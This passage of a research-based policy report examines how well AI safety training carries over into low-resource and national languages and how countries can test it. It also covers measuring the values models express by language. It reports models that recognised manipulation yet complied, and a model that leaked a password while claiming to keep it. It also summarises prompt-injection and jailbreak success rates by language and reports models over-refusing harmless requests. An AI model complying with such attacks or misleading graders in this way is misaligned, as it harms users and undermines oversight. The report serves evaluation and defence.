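| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 92.0% | 43% |

Belarusian has fewer native speakers than Tajik or Yoruba but did far better. It has more digital resources than either, and it is closely related to Russian, which models handle well. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction cut compliance by about half, so it has some effect in those languages but is much less reliable.

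The study covers only one model and uses machine translations. Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir. Still, the difference between 25% and 92% is too large for a few awkward sentences to explain.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model that helps with a harmful request in Khmer may not have detected the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to tell these apart by testing three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages with the most text, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the group with the least. They rarely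 refused harmless requests in any group.

The researchers then built a direction from ten high-resource languages in the same way as before and scored requests in the other languages along it. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models therefore still contained information about harm that they were not using. But harmful requests in the low-resource languages tended to score lower than they would have in English.

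Suppose a model refuses whenever a request scores above 5. In English, harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 0. In Khmer, the averages are 3 and −2. The two kinds are still easy to tell apart in Khmer, but the model answers most of the harmful ones because they fall below 5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for Khmer would fix most of the problem. (The numbers are invented, and a real model has no single threshold written into it.)

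This explanation is compatible with the African results. A language can retain only a small part of the English signal and still keep harmful and harmless requests apart if the scores within each group don't vary much. But Aziz and colleagues' title is a little too strong. They found that some requests still got an answer after they added the direction, and they accept that some languages may need new training because the two groups overlap too much.

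Larger models can also recognise a problem and fail to act on it. Lee and colleagues examined cases in which the same model answered one version of a task safely and another unsafely. In roughly a third of the cases with visible reasoning, the model's reasoning identified the attempt to manipulate it, but the model still complied.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched two 8-billion-parameter models for "safety neurons", small units that strongly affect the output for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. They then identified the ones that English shares with another language, which make up less than 0.3% of all neurons.

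Disabling these shared neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the success rate of attacks in languages other than English from 18% to 28% on one test. Disabling the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Languages that shared more safety neurons with English tended to be safer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that other languages depend on the English safety mechanisms. Their figures suggest this is only part of the explanation, because disabling all the safety neurons in each language had a much larger effect, raising Qwen's average across languages by 26 points.

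Safety depends on language more in some models than in others. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared the internal features linked to harmful or safe answers with the features that identify a prompt's language. The two sets were largely separate in Gemma but tangled together in Llama and Qwen, most of all in the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest.

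Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models. In their lowest language group, Gemma refused 70% of harmful requests, Llama 33% and Qwen 29%. Three models are too few to prove that the separation causes better transfer, but such an effect would explain why Gemma does so well for its size.

The research on mechanisms is encouraging for a country that wants to help, because the fix may not need much data. Aziz and colleagues adjusted three models with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. Afterwards, the models' refusal rate was on average 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Two earlier methods using the same data produced gaps of 33.6 and 6.8 points.

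The quality of training examples seems to matter more than their number. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. A country can adjust an open model this way itself, but it needs the lab to adjust GPT or Claude.

### Models that use tools

A model connected to tools can open web pages, send messages or run programs, so it must decide which actions to refuse as well as what to write. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant web page. A model could refuse straight away, or open the page and then decide how to answer. On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages. Every model opened it more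 often in the other languages than in English.

The four closed models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo, a Nigerian language, than in English. They opened the page for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo. The rate for harmless requests was about 95% in both languages, so the rise for harmful ones did not simply reflect a general habit of opening more pages.

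The next table compares English with the averages for Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Models | Opened the page, English | Opened the page, other languages | Harmful answer after opening it, English | Harmful answer after opening it, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Open, 27–31 billion | 33.1% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 62.8% |
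| Closed | 39.1% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 60.7% |

The small models opened many more pages in the other languages than in English, but a smaller share of the answers that followed were harmful, mostly because the models did not understand the request or could not write a usable answer. Harmful answers still rose from about 40% of all requests in English to about 49% in the other languages. The closed models had better language skills, and the harmful share of their answers was higher in the other languages than in English. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, opened the page for 21% of English requests and gave a harmful answer in 44% of those cases, or about 9% of all English requests. In Igbo, it opened the page for 77% of requests and gave a harmful answer in 80% of those cases, or about 62% of all Igbo requests.

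When Nawal and colleagues also translated the deployment instructions and tool descriptions into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, the closed models opened pages for harmful requests 6 to 12 percentage points more often. A ministry that writes its chatbot's instructions in Estonian should not assume that they work as well as English ones.

Government institutes in eight countries and the European Commission found a much smaller language effect when they jointly tested two unnamed models. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the models were only marginally safer in English, where they passed about 40% of the tasks, and some comparisons showed no difference or favoured another language. Safety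 was poor overall, since even in their best languages one model passed about 57% of the tasks and the other 35%, whereas some results in an earlier test of ordinary conversation had reached about 99%.

The two studies measured different things. Nawal and colleagues gave the model harmful requests and recorded whether it opened the page, which a program can check in a log. The joint test also included harmless tasks with a hidden risk, and a model failed these if it refused to do them, so the test's pass rate combines safety with competence.

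The joint test was also small. The datasets that Seah and colleagues list add up to 158 tasks per language, so a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of nearly eight points either way for each model. A moderate gap between languages could easily go unnoticed. However, people judged the results of the joint test, and the automated judges disagreed with the human judges in 23% to 28% of cases. Nawal and colleagues used an automated judge to rate how harmful answers were, so their figures for opening pages are more reliable than their figures for harm.

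### What to expect in Icelandic and Estonian

None of these studies tested Icelandic, Estonian, Welsh or Faroese. The closest guides to how well safety training carries over into these languages are the kind of model, the amount of text in the language and the model's task.

In ordinary conversation, the best closed models are probably almost as safe in small languages as in English. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were as safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in English, and leading models already handle Icelandic and Estonian grammar well. The main reason for doubt is that labs may have closed the safety gap by hiring Bengali or Swahili speakers to check their models' refusals, and they have less commercial reason to do that for a language with 350,000 speakers. A large model from a well-known company can also have a substantial gap, as Mistral Large 3 did.

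A small open model that a ministry runs on its own machines is a bigger worry. Results in Estonian would probably be closer to those in Belarusian than in Tajik, since Estonia's national corpus has 3.8 billion words and Tajikistan's has about 58 million. But even in Belarusian, Qwen2.5-14B helped with a quarter of the harmful requests, five times the English rate. Belarusian also benefits from its similarity to Russian, while Estonian's nearest large relative is Finnish, which has far less text than Russian.

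Adapting a model to a language can make it less safe, as seems to have happened with the Thai and Norwegian versions of Llama. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that training on a new language can weaken safeguards even when the training text is harmless.

The evidence on models with tools does not support a confident guess about whether a newer model would open the wrong page more often in Icelandic. The largest increases came in languages such as Igbo and Lao, and the closed models in that study were older or smaller than the best ones in the conversation test.

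*Schützen* (2026) shows that a large safety test is feasible in a smaller European language. It collected 47,736 responses in Bulgarian from 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three models built for Bulgarian, and another 47,736 responses in German.

Even a test of that size could miss the kind of harm in the Hausa example if it counted only refusals. Someone who asks whether a local product is safe needs a correct answer. A model could refuse every criminal request in Icelandic and still give dangerous advice because it confused the names of two medicines.

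## Running a safety test in the national language

If no published study covers a country's language, the country can run its own safety test. It chooses which harms to test, translates existing prompts and adds local ones, collects a model's answers, grades them and reports the results to the lab.

A joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute is a good example to copy. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes and offices from Asia, Africa, Europe, North America and Australia tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. Both models are now old, so the method is more useful than the scores.

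### Choosing and translating the prompts

The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories: 251 for jailbreaking, 148 for privacy, and 100 each for violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The jailbreaking prompts used prompt injection, a technique for making a model ignore its instructions and, for example, reveal a password. Native speakers translated the prompts or corrected machine translations, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts in nine languages. Some languages got only part of the set.

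Before collecting answers, the organisers wrote down what counted as acceptable in each category. A model could give facts about tax evasion, for instance, but not enable or encourage it. Another country might replace the intellectual property category with medical advice or fraud against pensioners.

Small translation choices can change what a prompt tests. One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds innocent. A helpful answer in Malay therefore reveals little about how the model treats forgery. Translators also had instructions to leave personal names unchanged, and Vij and colleagues admit that this can make prompts an odd mixture of languages. Leaving names unchanged would be more awkward in Icelandic and Estonian, which add case endings to names.

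A country needs someone who knows its law, as well as someone who knows its language, to check the prompts. One prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the Cantonese reviewer worked in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

### Adding harms specific to the country

Translated prompts cover only the harms that their writers thought of. For the Bulgarian and German test, *Schützen*, researchers adapted 3,663 general prompts per language by changing names, places and events. A question about visiting a Chinese labour camp became one about Belene, a former camp in Bulgaria. They also wrote 315 prompts for each country about its politics, history, ethnic relations and law.

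*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering seven Southeast Asian languages, separates translated prompts from local ones, which makes it easier to see what the local ones add. The translated prompts came from English safety tests. For the local prompts, native speakers listed 1,338 topics from their own countries and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them in both English and their own language. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automated judge rated safe.

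| Model | General, in English | General, translated | Local, in English | Local, in local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 86.7 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.8 | 95.2 | 88.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 70.9 |

GPT-4.1 was almost as safe in Southeast Asian languages as in English on translated prompts, but its share of unsafe answers rose from under 2% to 18% on local topics. It also did badly when the local prompts were in English, so most of the problem seems to be the subject rather than the language.

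The comparison is not entirely fair, because a different judge graded each kind of prompt. Gemma 3, which judged the local prompts in local languages, tends to label too much as harmful, so the real drop may be smaller.

Tasawong and colleagues also tested safety filters, which screen requests and answers for harm. The filters scored about 36 points lower on requests for content promoting local taboos than on general requests. But a filter that guessed at random would also have scored 36 points lower. On the measure they used, random guessing scores the same as the share of harmful prompts in the test, which was 58% in the general set and 22% in the taboo set. A country comparing translated and local prompts should use the same judge and the same share of harmful prompts for both.

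The country-specific prompts exposed much less unsafe behaviour in *Schützen*, where the six models analysed in each language gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of them. These figures do not match the paper's conclusion that most models got noticeably worse on local content, although its automated judge may have missed unsafe answers.

People also disagree more about local prompts. Some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not. Tasawong and colleagues added a "sensitive" label for such cases, which is better than counting them all as failures.

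### Telling a refusal from a misunderstanding

A model can look safe because it misunderstands harmful requests, as Aya 101's results in Yoruba showed. In the Singapore-led exercise, the Telugu reviewer marked many answers harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. One answer to a question about a person's parentage turned into an incoherent story about a film star.

Graders can catch harmless answers to misunderstood requests by checking both whether each answer is harmful and whether the model understood the request. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues did this in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (2026), which tested eight models that accept speech in five large European languages. They called such answers "safe by accident". OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe-response rate, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its answers were safe only by accident.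 Across all the models, the unsafe-response rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages.

Suppose a model misunderstands 60 of 100 requests in Faroese and gives harmful answers to 4 of the other 40. Its rate of harmful answers is 4% overall, but 10% among the requests it understood. The country should report both figures, because the second is a better guide to what may happen when the model's Faroese improves.

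Testers can usefully check their results by also asking a harmless version of each request. If the model cannot explain in the national language how banks detect forged signatures, its failure to explain how to forge one is weak evidence of good safety training.

Graders should also record the language of each answer. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and a refusal in English may not help someone who reads only Cantonese.

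### Grading by people and by automated judge

In the Singapore-led exercise, people rated on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model was which. Of the areas tested, jailbreaking defences were the weakest. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all the languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% and 14%.

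Native speakers checked the automated judge's verdicts in every language. The table shows how often they disagreed with it and one notable result for each language.

| Language | Judge and people disagreed | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Prompt injection worked on one model 64% of the time, against 26% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |
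| Mandarin | 10.6% | Each model handled about two-thirds of prompt injections safely |
| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 cases, the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not |
| French | 8.3% | Acceptable answers were only about one point rarer or commoner than in English |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 prompt injections worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points in a category |
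| Malay | 5% or less | Models sometimes warned against a request and then helped with it |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Unacceptable answers were about as common as in English |
| English | 5% or less | Most disagreements concerned privacy |

These figures seem to include disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal, since the French reviewers agreed with the judge on acceptability 97% of the time. They also don't follow the amount of text in each language, since the judge did worse in Japanese than in Kiswahili, which has far less text. The Farsi and Cantonese tests left out the jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages, so including them might have raised the Farsi and Cantonese figures.

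In the Japanese results, the judge missed many unacceptable answers. People found 81 of one model's answers to 400 ordinary requests unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. The judge's unsafe-response rates were therefore about 10% and 3%, compared with 20% and 7.5% when people rated the answers. The judge flagged no answers that people found acceptable, so it was useful for finding bad answers, but it missed too many to measure how common they were.

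Answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway fooled the judge most often. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that the password was *not* "Delta012", and the judge decided that the model had kept the secret.

High agreement can also be misleading when most answers are safe. In *Schützen*, people labelled a sample of 1,462 Bulgarian answers, and Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify text as safe or unsafe, matched their labels 88% of the time. The published scores imply that people labelled about 11% of the sample unsafe, so labelling every answer safe would have matched 89% of the time. The scores also imply that Llama Guard caught only about 7% of the unsafe Bulgarian answers and 18% of the unsafe German ones. GPT-4.1 caught about a quarter of the unsafe Bulgarian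 answers.

The researchers nevertheless used Llama Guard to grade all the answers. For nearly all the models, it classified more than 95% of answers as safe, and Claude 3.7 reached 99.92% in both languages. Among the models tested in both languages, Llama 3.2 1B had the largest gap, with 98.8% in German and 90.9% in Bulgarian. The true rates are probably lower, and the study is weak evidence that safety training carries over well into Bulgarian.

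A country can still use a judge to save work if people check every answer the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 answers and people find that 3% of the sample are unsafe. The country should add about 27 unsafe answers to its count.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The reviewers in the exercise could see the model's name and the judge's verdict, which may have influenced them. It would be better to hide both, have two people grade each answer and ask a third to settle disagreements. Reading hundreds of harmful answers is unpleasant, so graders should work in short sessions and be free to skip items.

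### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. A safety test therefore also needs harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running program. *Schützen* has 999 prompts of this kind in each language.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), Yoon, Park and Ritter examined whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. They compared four open models with and without safety training on 300 prompts per language. An automated judge chose the more helpful answer in each pair. They measured the loss in helpfulness as the win rate of the version without safety training, counting ties as partial wins.

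The next table shows how much higher this cost was, on average, in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. The last column includes only pairs of answers of similar length, because judges may favour longer answers.

| Model | Extra cost, all answers | Extra cost, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 points | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
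| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Safety training had greater drawbacks for speakers of the other languages than for English speakers with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, and about the same with Llama. The drawbacks were smaller with Qwen3, but its safety training also had less effect outside English, which left those users less protected.

Much of the loss in helpfulness came from answers with fewer practical steps or examples rather than from refusals, so a test that only counts refusals would miss it. None of the five languages is small, and the results vary too much between models to predict what would happen in Estonian.

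A country cannot repeat this experiment on GPT or Claude because it cannot obtain versions without safety training. But it can ask bilingual speakers to compare the answers to the same harmless prompts in Estonian and English. A worse answer in Estonian could be due to either safety training or the model's weak Estonian, but the lab would still learn where users are getting less help.

### How many prompts are enough

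A difference between two languages may be due to chance if the test is small. For two unsafe-response rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts needed in each language is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 5% rate takes about 585 prompts per language, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300.

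The 699 prompts in the Singapore-led exercise were therefore enough to detect the larger of these differences across all categories combined, but not within a single category. A test with 100 prompts can reliably distinguish a 5% rate only from a rate of about 17% or higher.

If the judge catches only half of the unsafe answers, rates of 2% and 5% look like 1% and 2.5%, and the country needs about 1,200 prompts instead of 585 to tell the two rates apart. Repeating a prompt shows how much a model's answers vary, but it does not replace new prompts.

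The formula assumes that each language has its own independent set of prompts. If both use translations of the same prompts, the country can compare the results pair by pair, which often requires fewer prompts. In the Korean result, for example, 127 attacks worked in only one language. If language made no difference, these should have split about evenly, but they split 98 to 29, which is very unlikely to be chance.

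Human grading is affordable at this scale. Grading 585 answers at three minutes each would take one person about 29 hours. At the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid their annotators, this would cost about $530 per grader for each model and language.

### Leaving severe risks to specialists

This kind of test is unsuitable for the most severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced cyberattacks in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026). The brief recommends measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the knowledge, time and tools they already have. Refusal counts do not measure this. Measuring uplift requires subject experts who are also native speakers, and a baseline of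 what people can already find by searching in that language.

The test questions can help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises keeping them private, checking export-control law, and vetting the translators and translation services that handle them. It suggests testing a few priority languages in full and setting a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, since an attacker can choose any language that works.

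A small country should leave tests of weapons knowledge and advanced hacking to specialist institutes, and offer them trusted native speakers. The Singapore-led exercise divided its work similarly. Britain ran the cyber tests, with more than 130,000 prompts, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The country can test fraud, privacy, medical advice and over-refusal itself, because its police officers and nurses can recognise a dangerous answer.

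### Reporting to the lab

A lab needs enough detail to reproduce each failure. The report should give the prompt, the answer, an English translation of both and the reason for the grade, along with the model version, date and settings. In one case, a model was asked for defence secrets and refused in both English and Farsi, but the Farsi answer went on to recommend sharing such information through apps like Telegram. The judge missed this. An engineer who saw only the word "unsafe" would not know what to fix.

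The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often graders disagreed, rather than giving one overall score. It also advises testing the model separately from the finished product, which may have extra safety filters. If the model refuses a request in Icelandic but the product's filter would have let it through, the lab should fix the filter, because retraining the model would not help.

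## Measuring which values a model expresses in the language

Safety tests look for answers that nearly everyone would call harmful. People also ask chatbots whether to leave an unhappy marriage, how much they owe their ageing parents and whether immigration is good for the country. A government may want to know which views a model expresses on such questions, and whether they differ in the national language, before deciding whether the model should match national opinion.

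### Comparing a model with a survey

Researchers usually take questions from an international survey, most often the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples in dozens of countries. They put the same questions to a model and compare the answers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) reduces each question to one number per country, the weighted share of respondents who take the affirmative side. A model that answers each question many times can be scored the same way.

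A prompt can point to Iceland by being written in Icelandic or by mentioning that the user is from Iceland. Separating the two effects takes four versions of each question. The figures in this invented example are the share of a model's answers that agree with a statement. 55% of Icelanders agree with it.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Icelandic | Language effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
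| Iceland named | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| Country effect | −10 points | −8 points | |

On average, switching to Icelandic lowers agreement by 3 points and naming Iceland lowers it by 9. The effects overlap, perhaps because a question in Icelandic already suggests where the user lives. With both changes, the model is 3 points from the Icelandic figure, down from 15. A tester who ran only the first and last versions would see a 12-point drop and could not tell how much came from the language.

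### Advice about family and work

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, applied this design in April to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models advised users from ten countries on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. The abstract counts seven languages, though the results list nine. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). These are the averages for all three models:

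| | Asked in English | Asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | 4.23 | 3.94 |
| Country named | 3.71 | 3.74 |

Naming the country had a larger effect than changing the language, which made almost no difference to the average once the country was named. The 4.23 figure is the least reliable because it is based on only 30 answers, which the judges scored as advice to an American.

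The average also combines shifts in opposite directions. When both prompts named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, which was not statistically significant, but a small effect is still possible. The results for Claude (p = 0.017) and Gemini (p = 0.034) are also tentative, because correcting for testing three models would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Claude's result would then be borderline and Gemini's would not be significant.

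The audit's main conclusion is that the models were on average 0.76 points more individualist than the people in these countries. This is much less reliable than the language comparison, because it depends on matching each dilemma to a survey question, and some of the matches look wrong. For example, the audit compares advice about a wife's career with question 75, which it describes as a question about gender roles but which asks about confidence in universities. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same survey, lists question 75 under trust in institutions.

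The audit's conversion of survey answers to the five-point scale is also suspect. On the question it uses for attitudes to authority, China scores exactly 1 and Mexico exactly 5, which would require every respondent in each country to have given the same extreme answer. This does not affect the comparison between languages, which uses none of these survey figures.

### Telling the model which country to consider

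In July, Wedgwood and colleagues compared several ways of indicating a country to a model. They asked four models 101 survey questions in 13 combinations of country and language. One prompt was simply in the local language. The others stated the user's country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

The researchers measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each answer and the spread of people's answers. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to the local population, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the model moved further away.

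| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Answers as a local | Predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language changed many answers, but for three of the four models the changes moved the answers slightly further from the opinions of the people who speak it. A ministry therefore can't assume that a chatbot will reflect local opinion just because it writes in the local language.

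Asking for a prediction worked best for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen, so these models contain some information about national opinion that they don't use when a user only mentions a country. But it closed only about a fifth of the original gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and Gemini gave no usable answer to 21% of the prediction questions.

The models did well on religion and badly on trust in institutions. They improved least for Britain, Canada and the United States, where opinion was already fairly close to the models' default answers. Iceland could be a similar case, but the study did not include it. Three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian or Hindi did no better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting local answers, so a national model will not necessarily predict national opinion better.

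Models also make countries look too similar. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 everyday situations. On average, the predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest.

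Asking in local languages helped modestly in the 16 societies where the researchers tried it. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between Algerians' and Saudis' answers in either English or Arabic. Icelandic should indicate a speaker's country better than Arabic does, because nearly everyone who speaks it lives in one country.

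### Political neutrality in 16 languages

In November, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by having 11 models write roughly 74,000 short texts on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, a model wrote ten texts in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. A program then placed the neutral texts on a scale between the model's texts in favour and its texts against. This shows whether a model's neutral position shifts between languages, without the researchers having to define left and right.

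The position of the neutral texts varied by language. On immigration, the English texts were closer than average to the case against, and the German texts were closer to the case for. On climate change, the reverse was true. Language, including its interaction with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12%. These differences between languages were broadly similar across models, so a country could not avoid them by changing supplier.

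However, the systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was among texts by the same model on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the ten prompts were worded differently. Language therefore explained about 7% of all the variation. Part of that may be due to the translations, since each language had only one set, produced by Claude. Replacing one word in a prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 on the researchers' scale, while changing the language moved it by 0.28.

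The researchers then checked whether the shifts followed the opinions of each language's speakers. They matched 11 of the topics to World Values Survey questions and detected no link on any of them. With only 16 languages, the test could have missed any link that wasn't strong. Still, the results give no evidence that a model's neutral text in Greek is closer to what Greeks think.

Results from other political tests differ on how much language matters. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models in English, Spanish and French on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of the two models in four or five of the ten possible pairs, though some of those models had scored close together in English. The broad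 pattern held with a new translation, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the questionnaire.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe a study by Weeber and others that used 239 statements from voting-advice websites and found very few differences between five Western European languages. They review another study, by Helwe and others, in which changing the language shifted models' answers about two and a half times as much as assigning the models a nationality. In the April and July tests, naming a country generally had a larger effect than changing the language. The studies used different questions and mentioned nationality in different ways, so they don't give a country a general rule to rely on, and it would need to run the test on the questions it cares about.

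### What a national average leaves out

In the invented example, 45% of Icelanders do not agree with the statement. Even a model that matched the national average would often give individual Icelanders answers they reject.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, August 2026) put 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey to ten models and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. It scored agreement on each question by dividing the distance between a person's answer and the model's by the number of options and subtracting the result from 1. If a person chose 4 on a five-point scale and the model chose 2, their agreement was 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

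The models agreed most with people in Scandinavia and central Europe and least with people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. They also agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or less religious. Agreement differed by 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria and by 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims.

A person's country explained between 7% and 28% of the differences in how closely individuals agreed with a model, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, such as income and religion, together explained about as much. Country and these characteristics combined never explained more than 43%. An Estonian report that compared a model only with the average Estonian would not show whether the model agreed less with pensioners, Russian speakers or the unemployed than with everyone else.

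A model's answers also tend to vary less than a population's. When the researchers asked each question 20 times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions, GPT-5.5 to 54% and DeepSeek V4 to only 15%. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) similarly found that people disagreed widely within each of five countries, while models gave mostly secular answers that valued self-expression, except in Hindi, where some models became more traditional.

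High agreement scores can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.75, but it often chose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so the score may partly reflect caution rather than shared values.

### Whether survey answers are credible

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, February 2026) shows that the same model can appear close to American values or far from them, depending on how it is tested. Libovický compared one small Mistral model's answers to 143 survey questions with those of Americans. When the model explained its reasoning before each answer and Libovický sampled many runs, the average squared difference was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When Libovický used only the model's most likely output, the difference was 0.188, well above the largest difference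 between any two of the human populations (0.069, between Germany and Iran).

A model can match a population's average answers and still miss how those answers are connected. Suppose half of a country's people think religion should matter more in public life, and the same half think mothers of young children should stay at home. A model that answers each question at random will match both averages but miss the connection between the two opinions. Libovický measured how far such connections differed between models and people. The Mistral set-up with the best average scored 1.62 on this measure, whereas no two human populations were more than 0.95 apart. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers, taking dozens of samples and using more than one measure.

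A more basic objection is that survey answers may not predict what a model does when someone asks for help. A model might answer that it has no religious views, then advise an employee to skip a religious festival for a work trip. One response is to test models with scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turns a question about the importance of religion into a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "support" and "oppose". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score for supporting the change is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

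Forcing a model to choose between options avoids some refusals and noncommittal ratings. When asked survey questions directly, a small Llama model refused up to 30% of them, and a small Qwen model gave a 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40% of its answers. Companies often don't reveal the probabilities their commercial models assign to each option, but a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the choices.

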